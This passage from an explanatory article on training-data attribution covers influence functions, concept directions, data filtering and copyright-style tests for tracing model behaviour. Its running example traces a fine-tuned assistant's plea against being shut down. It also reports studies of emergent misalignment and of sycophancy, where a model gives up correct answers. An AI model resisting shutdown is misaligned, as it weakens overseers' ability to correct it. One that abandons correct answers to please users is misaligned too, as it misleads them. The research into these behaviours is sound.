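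In their comparison, BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, which seems to contradict Chang and colleagues. The difference comes from the contrastive score, which subtracts the result for "Paris is in Germany" from the result for "Paris is in France". This cancels out "Paris", so BM25 is left searching for "France". When the researchers ranked sentences using only the result for the right answer, BM25 improved substantially.

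### Recovering a point of grammar

Grammar provides a clearer test because removing the relevant sentences usually harmed the model's performance. In Sindlinger and colleagues' largest model, accuracy fell from 75% to 50% (no better than guessing) on reflexive pronouns, from 86% to 54% on words that need a negative, such as "anymore", and from 59% to 45% on word order in questions. The exception was the use of "there" with quantity words, where accuracy fell only from 98% to 91%.

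The best influence method recovered these sentences unevenly, from up to 86% of the top ten for "there" to 30% for reflexives. Some of the percentages are based on few examples, since only 69 test pairs for "there" and 33 for negatives met the researchers' conditions.

BM25, by contrast, scored 100% on reflexives. But some of the 70% of sentences that the influence method seemed to get wrong were not mistakes. For "The boy hurt himself", an influential sentence might be "The boy hurt his knee". It has no reflexive, but its pronoun agrees with "boy", so a model could learn about agreement from it. For "I'm not playing anymore", the related sentences had either a negative or a word like "anymore", but not both. BM25 searches only for "himself", so it misses sentences with "his" that the model may have learned from.

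The results for reflexives also changed as training data increased. Fewer of the top ten sentences contained a reflexive, and more contained related constructions instead. This lowers the precision score, but it may mean that the models trained on more text were drawing on a broader pattern.

The sentences that contained the right feature often contained the query's exact word too, but how often depended on the feature. Among the retrieved reflexives and questions, fewer than 3% used a different form from the one in the query, so a query with "himself" mostly retrieved other sentences with "himself". Among words that need a negative, about 30% did, and a query with "at all" could retrieve sentences with "anymore" or "ever".

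For reflexives and negatives, the researchers got these results only when their ranking contrasted the right sentence with a wrong one. Anyone tracing a plea against shutdown has no ready-made wrong sentence to contrast with it.

### What a model loses without the related sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues classified the related sentences but didn't remove them to test whether they mattered. Dai and colleagues ran that test for 15 points of grammar. They trained five models with 67 million weights on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each point, they used hand-written rules to set aside the direct evidence, meaning sentences containing the construction itself. They then took the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training data, as indirect evidence.

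They removed these 60,000 sentences, retrained each model from the same starting weights, and tested it on sentence pairs not used in the selection. For comparison, they did the same with 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and then with the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, for four of the 15 points.

| Right and wrong sentence | All data | Without random sentences | Without BM25's choice | Without influential sentences |
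| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carl cures those horses / that horses | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / suffers | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| Only Bill would ever complain / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| No man has revealed more than 5 forks / at least 5 forks | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 40.1 |

For every point and every model, removing the influential sentences did more damage than removing random ones, by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences with the most similar vocabulary usually made little difference. This is the strongest evidence here that influence functions find something word search misses, because it comes from retraining rather than from reading the top results.

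Removing the influential sentences for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points and on any other by a median of 0.3. So the method had not simply selected sentences that help with grammar in general.

Dai and colleagues then compared the influential sentences with the random ones. Measured by BM25, the influential sentences were only 15% to 33% closer to the test sentences in vocabulary, but they were much closer in structure. Each rule for direct evidence combines several conditions, and a sentence can meet some without meeting all. On the 11 points where the rates could be compared, the influential sentences met the structural conditions at 1.3 to 62 times the rate of the random ones, with a median of 4.7.

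One test compares "A lot of patients who can sell some couch investigate themselves" with the same sentence ending in "itself". An influential sentence for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." In both, the reflexive has to agree with the plural subject, not the singular noun in between. The two sentences share the word "themselves", so even indirect evidence can share some wording with the query.

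The share of direct evidence depends on how far down the ranking a researcher reads. For "there" with quantity words, 90% of the top 100 sentences contained the construction itself, compared with 61% of the top 1,000 and 15% of the top 60,000. These figures are consistent with the 86% that Sindlinger and colleagues found for the top ten. Someone who read only the top results would conclude that the model had learned from direct examples, and would miss tens of thousands of related sentences further down. For two of the rarest constructions, direct evidence made up less than 2% of even the top 100.

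Some of the "indirect" evidence was direct. The rule for "those horses" used a fixed list of nouns, so it classed a sentence with "those products" as indirect because "products" wasn't on the list. The largest drops in score also tended to be on grammar points that the models had barely learned. On one of these, they scored 31% before any removal, while guessing would score 50%.

On the five points with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 random direct examples did less damage than removing the influential indirect ones. This doesn't mean that direct examples teach less, because the experiment compared a random sample of direct examples with the most influential indirect ones, and in most cases plenty of direct examples remained.

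### From small models to large ones

Several of these results suggest that influential documents share less wording with a reply as models grow. Grosse and colleagues saw this change most clearly between models with 810 million and 52 billion weights. In Ruis and colleagues' study, the larger model's top documents contained the answer to a factual question less often, although only 16 of the 40 questions were the same for both models. Sindlinger and colleagues' results for reflexives changed in the same direction, but model size and training data increased together, so either could explain the change.

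Dai and colleagues found shared structure even in models with less than a tenth of the weights of Grosse and colleagues' smallest, probably in part because their method was different. Grosse and colleagues traced one reply at a time, so a passage could rank high by matching a single phrase. Dai and colleagues traced several hundred sentence pairs together, so matching the wording of one pair counted for little if the others used different words. Grammatical agreement is also a much simpler pattern than a wish to go on existing, so a small model may learn only the agreement.

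The two kinds of evidence come from models of very different sizes. The largest model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained with and without a feature had about 356 million weights. The model whose influential passages shared the theme of the plea was almost 150 times as large, and nobody retrained it without those passages. Grosse and colleagues noted in 2023 that even this model was far smaller than the leading models of the time. Dai and colleagues cite a finding by Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways. It is therefore reasonable to expect influential documents to matter in large models too, but Dai and colleagues expect the balance of wording and structure to shift.

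Repeating their experiment on a large model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, because it took 275 training runs and each would cost millions. Testing one theme would take far fewer runs, but someone would first have to find the texts that contain it. A rule can pick out sentences with "himself" or "those", but it could miss a theme such as a threatened agent's wish to continue, which may appear in a scene about a snake.

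Post-training adds another difficulty. The refusal to consent to a shutdown came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any model Grosse and colleagues analysed, and they ranked only pre-training data. The passages about HAL and the desert help explain how the assistant could give such a reply, but not why it gave that reply instead of another.

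## Can attribution be aimed at a trait instead of a sentence?

A developer who traces a model's plea against shutdown to its training data usually wants to know why the model resists being switched off. An influence function explains only why the model wrote one particular string of words. Suppose the model replies, "I would rather you didn't shut me down, since I think I can still be useful." Every token in the reply contributes to its gradient, so a document can score highly because it makes the model better at polite refusals, at sentences with "since" in the middle, or at talking about usefulness. Quite different documents could score highly for another plea with the same meaning.

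Contrasting the plea with a compliant reply removes some of this, as does pooling hundreds of queries, which Dai and colleagues did for grammar. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sentence with a direction inside the model that represents the trait.

### From a sentence to a direction

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. Texts that share a trait often shift these numbers in a similar way. To find the shift, a researcher can collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average the activations of each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a concept direction, v. The researcher can then multiply a text's activations by v, number by number, and add up the products. The sum is the concept's activation on that text, and it is high when the text expresses the trait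 strongly.

Kowal and colleagues put this activation where the query's loss used to be:

influence of z on concept v = −(gradient of v's activation on the query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The Hessian H and the training document's gradient g(z) are the same as before, but the first term now measures how fast the concept's activation changes with each weight. The minus sign reflects that training moves the weights against the document's gradient, so a positive score means that the document strengthens the concept. Kowal and colleagues leave the minus sign out of their version.

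The calculation still needs text on which to measure the activation. Kowal and colleagues used replies from the fine-tuned model that another language model had rated as the clearest examples of the trait. The wording of those replies can therefore still affect the result, though less than when the goal is to explain the model's loss on that wording.

### Two shortcuts

This takes as long as ordinary influence, but two much faster methods follow from the formula after some drastic simplification.

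1. Treat the curvature as equal in every direction, so that the Hessian disappears.
2. Split each gradient into the effect of the weights on the activations and the effect of the activations on the concept or the loss. Ignore the first part for both texts. What remains is v multiplied by the negative gradient of the document's loss with respect to its activations, and the query has dropped out.
3. That negative gradient points the way the activations would have to move to make the training answer more probable. Approximate it by subtracting the activations on the model's own present answer from those on the training answer.

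The result is the projection difference, which Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used in work on personality traits in models:

projection difference = v · [activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer]

Leaving out the model's own answer gives the vector filter:

vector filter = v · activations on the training answer

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and v = (0.6, 0.8) represents the wish to go on existing. Training answer A has activations (2, 3), and the model's answer to the same prompt has (2, 2.5). Training answer B has activations (1, 2), and the model's answer to that prompt has (1, 0).

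| | Vector filter | Projection difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 | 3.6 − 3.2 = 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 | 2.2 − 0.6 = 1.6 |

The vector filter ranks A first because A expresses the trait more strongly. The projection difference ranks B first because the model's own answer to A's prompt already expresses the trait almost as strongly, so training on A would change the model little.

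On 1,000 training examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds. The projection difference took 142 seconds because it requires the model to write an answer to every prompt. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence 1,161, not counting the time to invert the Hessian. The two faster methods also work on the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset before training on it.

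The derivation shows how the methods are related. It doesn't show that the discarded terms are small, and only retraining can test that.

### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues used four fine-tuning sets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme political opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Training on such sets can cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad examples make a model behave badly in general. The researchers ranked the examples by how much they contributed to an "evil" trait, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, retrained the model, and had a judge score its answers.

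With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model of seven billion weights, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Its scores correlated with those from ordinary influence at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four, so the two methods measure partly different things. The methods also identified unusually harmful examples. Training on the full insecure-code set gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the most influential examples gave a score about ten times as high.

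The shortcuts did well when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour under test, as the opinions and the medical advice did. On the mathematics set, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and the projection difference was less reliable than ordinary influence. One problem in that set is about a girl who has $95 towards a $100 wallet, and the wrong answer given is that most shops would let her have it anyway. That answer doesn't sound evil, so it should barely activate an "evil" direction, but training on many such answers can still change how a model behaves. A method that only measures whether a text expresses the trait will miss texts that cause the trait without expressing it.

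Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised a base model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may be partly due to the smaller amount of data rather than the filter's selection, because the evil score generally rose as the researchers added conversations.

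### Grouping the influential examples

A list of top-ranked examples doesn't show what they have in common, so Kowal and colleagues grouped the examples with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a short description based on the texts that activate it. The researchers put every training example into a group for each feature it activated, then added up the influence of the examples in each group.

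One example is a fine-tuned model's reply to a question about revenge, which recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence gave the highest rank to groups of training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence instead favoured groups about slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes and crime, and nearly all of these groups' influence came from the harmful half of the data.

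Kowal and colleagues also report that the top group under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under ordinary influence. That ratio means little, because the first score measures a change in an activation and the second a change in loss. Removing whole groups and retraining gives better evidence, and the groups from Concept Influence had more effect on the evil trait in that test too. But the groups were very broad. The top fifth of them covered 70% of the training examples, so the test did not isolate a small set of responsible examples.

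### Bad advice of unequal effect

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) aim attribution at a trait without choosing a direction. They asked a misaligned model 44 questions, ten times each, and had a judge score every answer. They then combined the gradients of all the answers, giving aligned and misaligned answers to the same question opposite signs. Whatever the answers had in common, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancelled out.

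Every example in the researchers' training sets was harmful, so they could ask whether some did more damage than others. A model trained on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

| Examples removed (20% of the set) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
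| Least harmful, according to the safety classifier WildGuard | About 47% |

Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. These results come from 12 training runs per condition, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

To explain the ranking, the researchers had a judge rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. Influential examples tended to be more plainly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlation was moderate, and choosing training data by these ratings changed the model less than choosing it by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they cannot convincingly explain what makes an example influential. A model trained on the least influential fifth also gave less bad career advice, so part of the answer may be that models learn the task better from some examples.

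The rankings of which examples mattered also differed between models. For car advice, rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some of the correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering a model's data by another model's scores worked less well than using its own. A reader therefore can't find what these examples share from the texts alone, because a text's effect depends on what the model was like before training on it.

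### Starting from a change in behaviour

A researcher can also take the direction from a model's new behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a post-training method that uses pairs of answers to make the accepted one more likely and the rejected one less likely. After DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

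For 150 such prompts, they subtracted the activations on the earlier model's refusal from those on the later model's answer, and averaged the differences. They then computed the difference between the activations on the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely its direction matched that of the average. Many of the top pairs had prompts requesting crude comic stories or insults, with detailed instructions on tone, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. These pairs shared this pattern of compliance with the test prompts, though their subjects were often different.

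Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%. A variant of the method traced much of the problem to four of the 20 models that wrote the training answers, and dropping their data reduced harmful answers by 84%. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model as judge. Both alternatives did better than the cheaper method when the researchers removed only a few thousand pairs.

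### Traits that filtering did not remove

The same method failed on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Removing 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 training pairs with Goodfire's method didn't lower the rate.

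Blank and colleagues found no training pair in which a model gave in to a mistaken objection, and the accepted answers didn't agree with users more often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). The effect depended on which models had written the answers. In half of the data, the accepted answers came from a large, more sycophantic model and the rejected ones from a small, less sycophantic one. Training on that half produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the accepted and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. A random 75,000 pairs were enough for the full effect, so more than 70% of the dataset could be removed without changing the result.

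Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, got similar results for most of the seven habits they studied in a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3. They tried probes (simple classifiers that read a trait from the activations), activation methods, influence functions and a language model as judge. Removing the 10% of examples that a method ranked highest was generally no better than removing 10% at random. One of the habits was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data had no effect on the habit. They also deleted every bold marker from the data, and the model still used bold as often as before.

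Only the refusal of harmful requests fell after filtering. Filtering with a probe or the judge also worked when Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 risky financial tips into 6,000 harmless conversations. Misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 2.7% with the probe and to zero with the judge. Influence functions reduced them only to 12.2%, compared with 13.9% after random removal. Faulty code is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on ordinary habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of an assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings the character out. Training on coding problems alone produced, to some degree, every habit except refusal. They used a small sample of the data and a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, so the results of a full training run might differ.

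### The choice of direction

A researcher who picks a concept direction decides in advance how abstract the answer will be. Suppose a model's plea is copied from the line in the lighthouse story, and the researcher runs a vector filter with a direction for self-preservation. The top documents will be about prisoners, patients and HAL 9000, because the filter ranks texts by how strongly they express self-preservation. It would return the same list if the model had never pleaded. The researcher might then report that the plea reflects a theme, when the theme came from the choice of direction.

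Concept Influence is less prone to this, because it uses the fine-tuned model's gradients on its own replies. But its score still measures a change along the chosen direction, so it isn't surprising that a search aimed at "evil" returned slavery and crime in the revenge example. The retraining results are stronger evidence, because choosing a direction can't by itself make a retrained model's answers less harmful.

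Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, show that text can strongly match a trait but do little to cause it when used for training. They found sparse-autoencoder features that made four open models misaligned when strengthened, and ranked a million web pages by how much they activated these features. The top pages had recurring themes of villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on pages selected this way, lightly cleaned up, gave at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and that model was incoherent 32% of the time. When another model turned the same material into new questions and answers, the rate reached 10.4% with far less incoherence, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. The theme therefore had some effect, but only when the text was in a suitable form. These results don't show which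 pages originally created the features, and the models' real training data is not public.

A direction may also represent something less abstract than its name suggests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect harmful requests were over 98% accurate on data like their training examples, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data. Much of what they had learned was apparently surface patterns. Attribution with such a probe would find documents that share wording and mislabel them as sharing a concept.

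Even a sound direction may capture only one version of a trait. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues built a sycophancy direction from multiple-choice questions in which the user states an opinion and the model can agree or disagree. They used it to score the training data of three open models, and concluded that exposure to sycophancy may be greatest in supervised fine-tuning, which comes before DPO. They describe their scores as suggestive, not as proof of a cause. Blank and colleagues attribute the increase in sycophancy in OLMo 3, one of the same three models, to DPO, but they measured whether the model gave up correct answers to factual questions. Agreeing with a user's politics and giving up a correct answer are both sycophancy, but they may have different sources.

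### Checking a direction before trusting it

A researcher can test whether a direction controls the behaviour by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Yang and colleagues tried both adding and subtracting before they scored any data. Goodfire's direction made the earlier model comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present, as in the behaviour Goodfire wanted to explain. Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features per model, which almost never produced coherent misalignment.

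This test matters because a feature's description is based on the texts that activate it, and is weak evidence of what the feature does. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) switched off single features and checked the effects against predictions. Predictions based on a probe got the sign of the effect right in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions based on gradients.

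Steering doesn't show whether the direction tracks meaning or wording. To find out, the researcher needs examples in which wording and meaning don't match, such as an IT memo about shutting down a server, which contains no plea, and a patient's request for one more round of treatment. A direction for the wish to continue should score the patient's request higher. *Structured but Silent* (2026) applies a similar test to probes that detect what a request requires of a model. On requests with misleading wording, the probes got every label right about 60% of the time, compared with less than 40% for classifiers that used only the text, so the probes captured more than wording. But they still relied on wording to some extent, since they had scored over 92% on ordinary requests.

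A separate experiment should compare levels of abstraction. For the shutdown plea, a researcher could use one direction for computers that beg for more time, another for any threatened agent that wants to go on, and a third for all emotional appeals, as well as a plain search for the words of the reply. They would remove the same number of documents with each method, and the same number at random, then retrain for each condition and count the pleas on prompts not used to build the directions. Each condition needs several runs because identical settings can give different results. In Nautiyal's experiments, three such runs produced the planted word on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

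If removing a few near-copies of the lighthouse story stops the pleas, the many thematically related documents were irrelevant. If filtering by the direction for threatened agents is the only method that reduces the pleas more than random removal does, the case for a theme is much stronger, and it no longer depends on the researcher having looked for one. If no method does better than random removal, the cause may be spread across too many documents to filter out, or the model may have acquired the disposition before this stage of training.

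## Can the legal test be turned into a procedure for reading attribution results?

Removing the lighthouse story from a model's training data removes its wording, scene, plot and theme together. If the pleas against shutdown then stop, the story mattered, but the experiment can't show which part of it did. Courts separate such elements of a work using the three steps of the *Altai* test (abstraction, filtration and comparison). The same steps might work on a list of influential documents.

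No published work appears to apply the legal test to attribution results. Some researchers have formalised parts of the test for other purposes, and others have developed the retraining experiments needed to apply it. The procedure below combines their work, but nobody appears to have run it as a whole.

The nearest work concerns music. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, divide each attribution score into three parts:

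score of a document for an output = global part + group part + specific part

The global part is the document's average score over all outputs. The group part is its average over a cluster of similar outputs, minus the global part, and the specific part is whatever remains. Suppose a story scores 5 and 3 for two pleas, and 1 and −1 for two recipes. Its global part is 2, the average of all four scores. The pleas average 4, so their group part is 4 − 2 = 2. The first plea's score of 5 is therefore 2 + 2 + 1, where the 1 is the specific part.

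Han and colleagues applied this to four music generators, using nine versions of attribution. The global part accounted for between 1.4% and 65% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 0.2% expected by chance. To test whether the parts correspond to real effects, they removed the 3,000 of 30,000 recordings that scored highest on one part and retrained. At all three levels, this made the relevant outputs less probable than removing 3,000 random recordings did, though the differences were small.

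This helps with attribution because a document that scores highly for every output explains little about pleas in particular. But these levels describe how many outputs a document affects, while the legal levels describe how much of a document's detail matters. A story would have the same group score whether it influenced every plea through one memorable sentence or through its plot.

### Similarity as a saving in description length

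The most mathematical version of the legal test is by Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*. They ask how much easier the original work makes it to produce the disputed one:

derivation similarity = cost of producing the disputed work without the original − cost of producing it with the original

The measure is the length in bits of a computer program that outputs the disputed work, plus the logarithm of the program's running time. Without the running time, a very short program could get a low score by trying every possible text until it found the right one. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff would write the shortest program they could that has access to the original, and the defendant would write the shortest they could without that access.

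Both programs also get some material free: the unprotected parts of both works and any relevant background. This is where filtration comes in. Take the close paraphrase "Let me have tonight, Marta, because I still haven't counted all the ships", and suppose the idea of a threatened computer asking for more time is free. If the reply then costs 90 bits without the lighthouse story and 20 with it, the derivation similarity is 70. If the parties agree that the unfinished count of ships is also free, the cost without the story might fall to 50 bits, and the similarity to 30. (These figures are invented.)

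The parties have to settle which material is free to use before they calculate anything, so the answer to the hardest legal question is an input to the formula. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge this. They also leave abstraction to people, and they leave courts to decide how large a difference is too large. Because nobody can compute the shortest possible program in general, they recommend comparing the programs that the two sides actually write.

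They report that their framework gives the same results as the rulings in a series of well-known cases, but this is weaker support than it sounds. Their result for *Altai* follows from assuming that the shortest programs for producing OSCAR with and without ADAPTER are about equally long, and they assume this because the court had found no protected similarity left. This shows that the framework can express the court's reasoning, but it doesn't test whether someone who hadn't read the ruling would have reached it.

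The formula also leaves out the model that wrote one of the two texts it compares, so a reply could have a high derivation similarity to a story the model never saw. The formula resembles Morris and colleagues' measure of memorised bits, but that measure depends on what a particular model has learned.

### Common elements as stock elements

Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal*, concentrate on filtration. They propose measuring what counts as a stock element, which judges currently decide case by case. A generative model tends to reuse whatever is common in its training data, so its output can indicate which elements are generic and which are original. They demonstrate this with the language model GPT-2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The method depends on the training data being a fair sample of the culture.

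For two lighthouse stories, such a measure would probably place fog and a lonely keeper near the generic end and a computer that counts ships near the original end. The "more discerning" observer would sort them in roughly the same way.

Frequency is a poor guide to causes, though. Hacohen and colleagues mention a case in which a court let a company use the phrase "You've Got to Stand for Something" from a song because overuse had made it a cliché. A model that repeats such a phrase may still be reciting it word for word. The wish to go on existing is among the most common themes in literature, so a filter based on frequency would discard it before a developer could test whether it causes the pleas. Filtration for attribution has to remove effects that other texts would have produced equally well, however common or rare those texts' contents are.

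### Letting a model apply the test

*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses models to automate all three steps for pairs of images. One model describes each image's composition, colours and themes, and another removes whatever it classifies as unprotected. Three more score the similarity of what remains, then revise their scores based on one another's scores and reasons until they roughly agree. A final model gives the verdict.

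CopyJudge was right on 91.67% of images of cartoon characters and 93.33% of images based on famous artworks. The researchers had picked these small sets by hand, with equal numbers of infringing and non-infringing images. On 4,000 pairs from a public dataset, accuracy was 75.67%. The scores of the simplest rival methods imply that about 27% of those pairs counted as infringing, so a method that always answered "no" would have been right on about 73%. "Infringing" meant that people had rated the similarity at 4 or 5 out of 5, since no court had ruled on any of the pairs.

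The three legal steps themselves added little. On a sample of 200 pairs, they raised a single model's accuracy from 73.7% to 76.5%, and repeated runs varied by about 1.7 points. Showing the model a few human-scored examples helped just as much.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, built a comparable system for text under European law. Its ten evaluators compare features such as narrative voice, characters, plot and scenes, and some look for stock elements or parody. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on old Dutch literature in translation, and similarity to those works rose on every dimension relevant to infringement. But the models' output already had some stylistic similarity to the works before fine-tuning, so anyone who measured only the fine-tuned models would have wrongly attributed all the similarity to the Dutch books.

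There are two reasons to be cautious about such scores. First, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, point out that judges disagree about which elements are expressive and apply the tests inconsistently, so there is no settled answer for a program to match. Second, no single cut-off would suit all works, because the amount of similarity that matters depends on the work. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, explain that a factual news article has "thin" protection, which covers only near-identical copying, while a novel has "thick" protection that extends to its characters and narrative structure.

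For attribution, these judges can check whether a rewritten story has kept its plot but lost its style. That question is narrower than whether a work infringes, and a person can verify the answer more easily.

### A model that never saw the work

None of these methods establishes that the model used the work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, approach that question by comparing a model with a "safe" one trained without access to the work. Their standard, near access-freeness, requires for every prompt and every possible answer that

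probability of the answer under the model ≤ 2ᵏ × its probability under the safe model

With k = 0, no answer may be more probable than it would have been without the work. With k = 3, an answer may be up to eight times as probable. A limit that holds for each answer also holds for any set of answers, such as all pleas against shutdown. If a model pleads in 30% of trials and a safe model pleads in 5%, the ratio is 6, so k must be at least log₂ 6, or about 2.6.

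*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a model can meet this standard and still reveal its training data word for word. The limit applies to each answer separately, and each answer can leak up to k bits, so a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all the data. In another example, a prompt that contains only a work's unprotected ideas makes the model return the whole work. A small difference in one answer therefore doesn't prove that a document had little effect, and any comparison that tests for a disposition has to cover many prompts.

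Cohen's alternative is named after the clean room, in which engineers rebuild a product from a description of what it does, as Altai's eight programmers did with OSCAR. He imagines the same person using two models, one trained on the full data and the other on data scrubbed of every work that stems from the original. If the person would very rarely produce something similar to the original with the scrubbed model, a good training method should ensure they rarely do so with the one trained on the full data.

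Cohen takes the test for substantial similarity as given, so his definition can't be used to place a cause on the scale from wording to theme. The useful part of his definition is the scrubbed dataset. Deleting the lighthouse story alone would leave its reprints, its fan sequels and the reviews that quote it, and the model could learn the line from any of them. Cohen cites an objection to near access-freeness by Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who note that it is no defence that you would have copied the same work from somewhere else. Scrubbing addresses this objection by removing the other sources too, but someone has to find them first.

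Saha, Huang and colleagues, in *The Access–Similarity Lens*, separate two questions that the other definitions combine. In their access test, a developer flips a coin to decide whether to train a model with or without the works that share protected expression with an original, and an accuser has to tell from the finished model which way it was trained. In their similarity test, the accuser has to reconstruct the original's expression from the model. An accuser could succeed at the first test and fail at the second, and thematic generalisation should produce that combination of results. For example, if a model pleads six times as often after training on shutdown stories, an accuser could easily tell that it had seen them, even if nobody could recover a sentence of any story.

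### When no single document matters

Removing documents one at a time may not reveal any that change the output. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, built image generators out of many small components, each trained on a different part of the data. To see what a generator would have produced without a particular training picture, they switched off every component trained on it and generated the image again with the same random noise. They did this for each training picture and recorded the largest change.

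Across 24 such generators, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the largest change shrank as the training set grew. The same was true when all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist were left out. Conventional retraining, which took 1,282 models, confirmed the pattern at a small scale. In one experiment with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever single picture was left out of training.

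Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, says in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that courts could use working attribution to determine whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence, but that this study gives reason to think attribution will fail for interesting models. The article also notes that nobody has settled whether language models behave this way.

Dai and Gifford's finding covers only the removal of single pictures, people or artists and, in one experiment, random batches of a fixed proportion. They didn't remove every picture that shared a subject or a composition. Removing a whole set of related documents could still have a large effect, as with the ten copies of the lighthouse story, so the procedure has to treat such a set as a unit.

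### From legal steps to experiments

Each part of the legal inquiry has a counterpart that a developer can carry out on a model.

| Legal step | What a court does | What a researcher would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual copying | Decides whether the defendant used the work | Trains the model with and without the documents |
| Abstraction | Describes the work at rising levels of generality | Rewrites the documents so that only the paraphrased content, scene, plot pattern or theme survives |
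| Filtration | Sets aside what the author cannot own | Subtracts the effect of matched control texts |
| Comparison | Judges how much protected material the defendant took | Calculates how much of the effect survives each rewriting |

Attribution identifies the documents, and retraining checks whether they matter. Resemblance alone doesn't show that they do. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may not have relied on the training text its output resembles, and *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same point about copyright infringement.

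Researchers can test abstractions by experiment. For each of Hand's levels of description, they can write new training texts that fit it, train a model on them and see whether the pleas come back. This avoids the problem with the chart Nichols submitted, whose labels Hand found too general. If a description is too general to capture what the model learned, training on texts written from it won't produce the pleas.

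The controls should match the stories in length, genre and vocabulary and also contain machines that talk, but no character in them should face being switched off. The researcher replaces the stories with the controls instead of deleting the stories, so that the amount of training stays the same. If science fiction about machines of any kind makes the model more dramatic, the controls will have that effect too, and subtracting their result removes it.

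### The switch-off example with numbers

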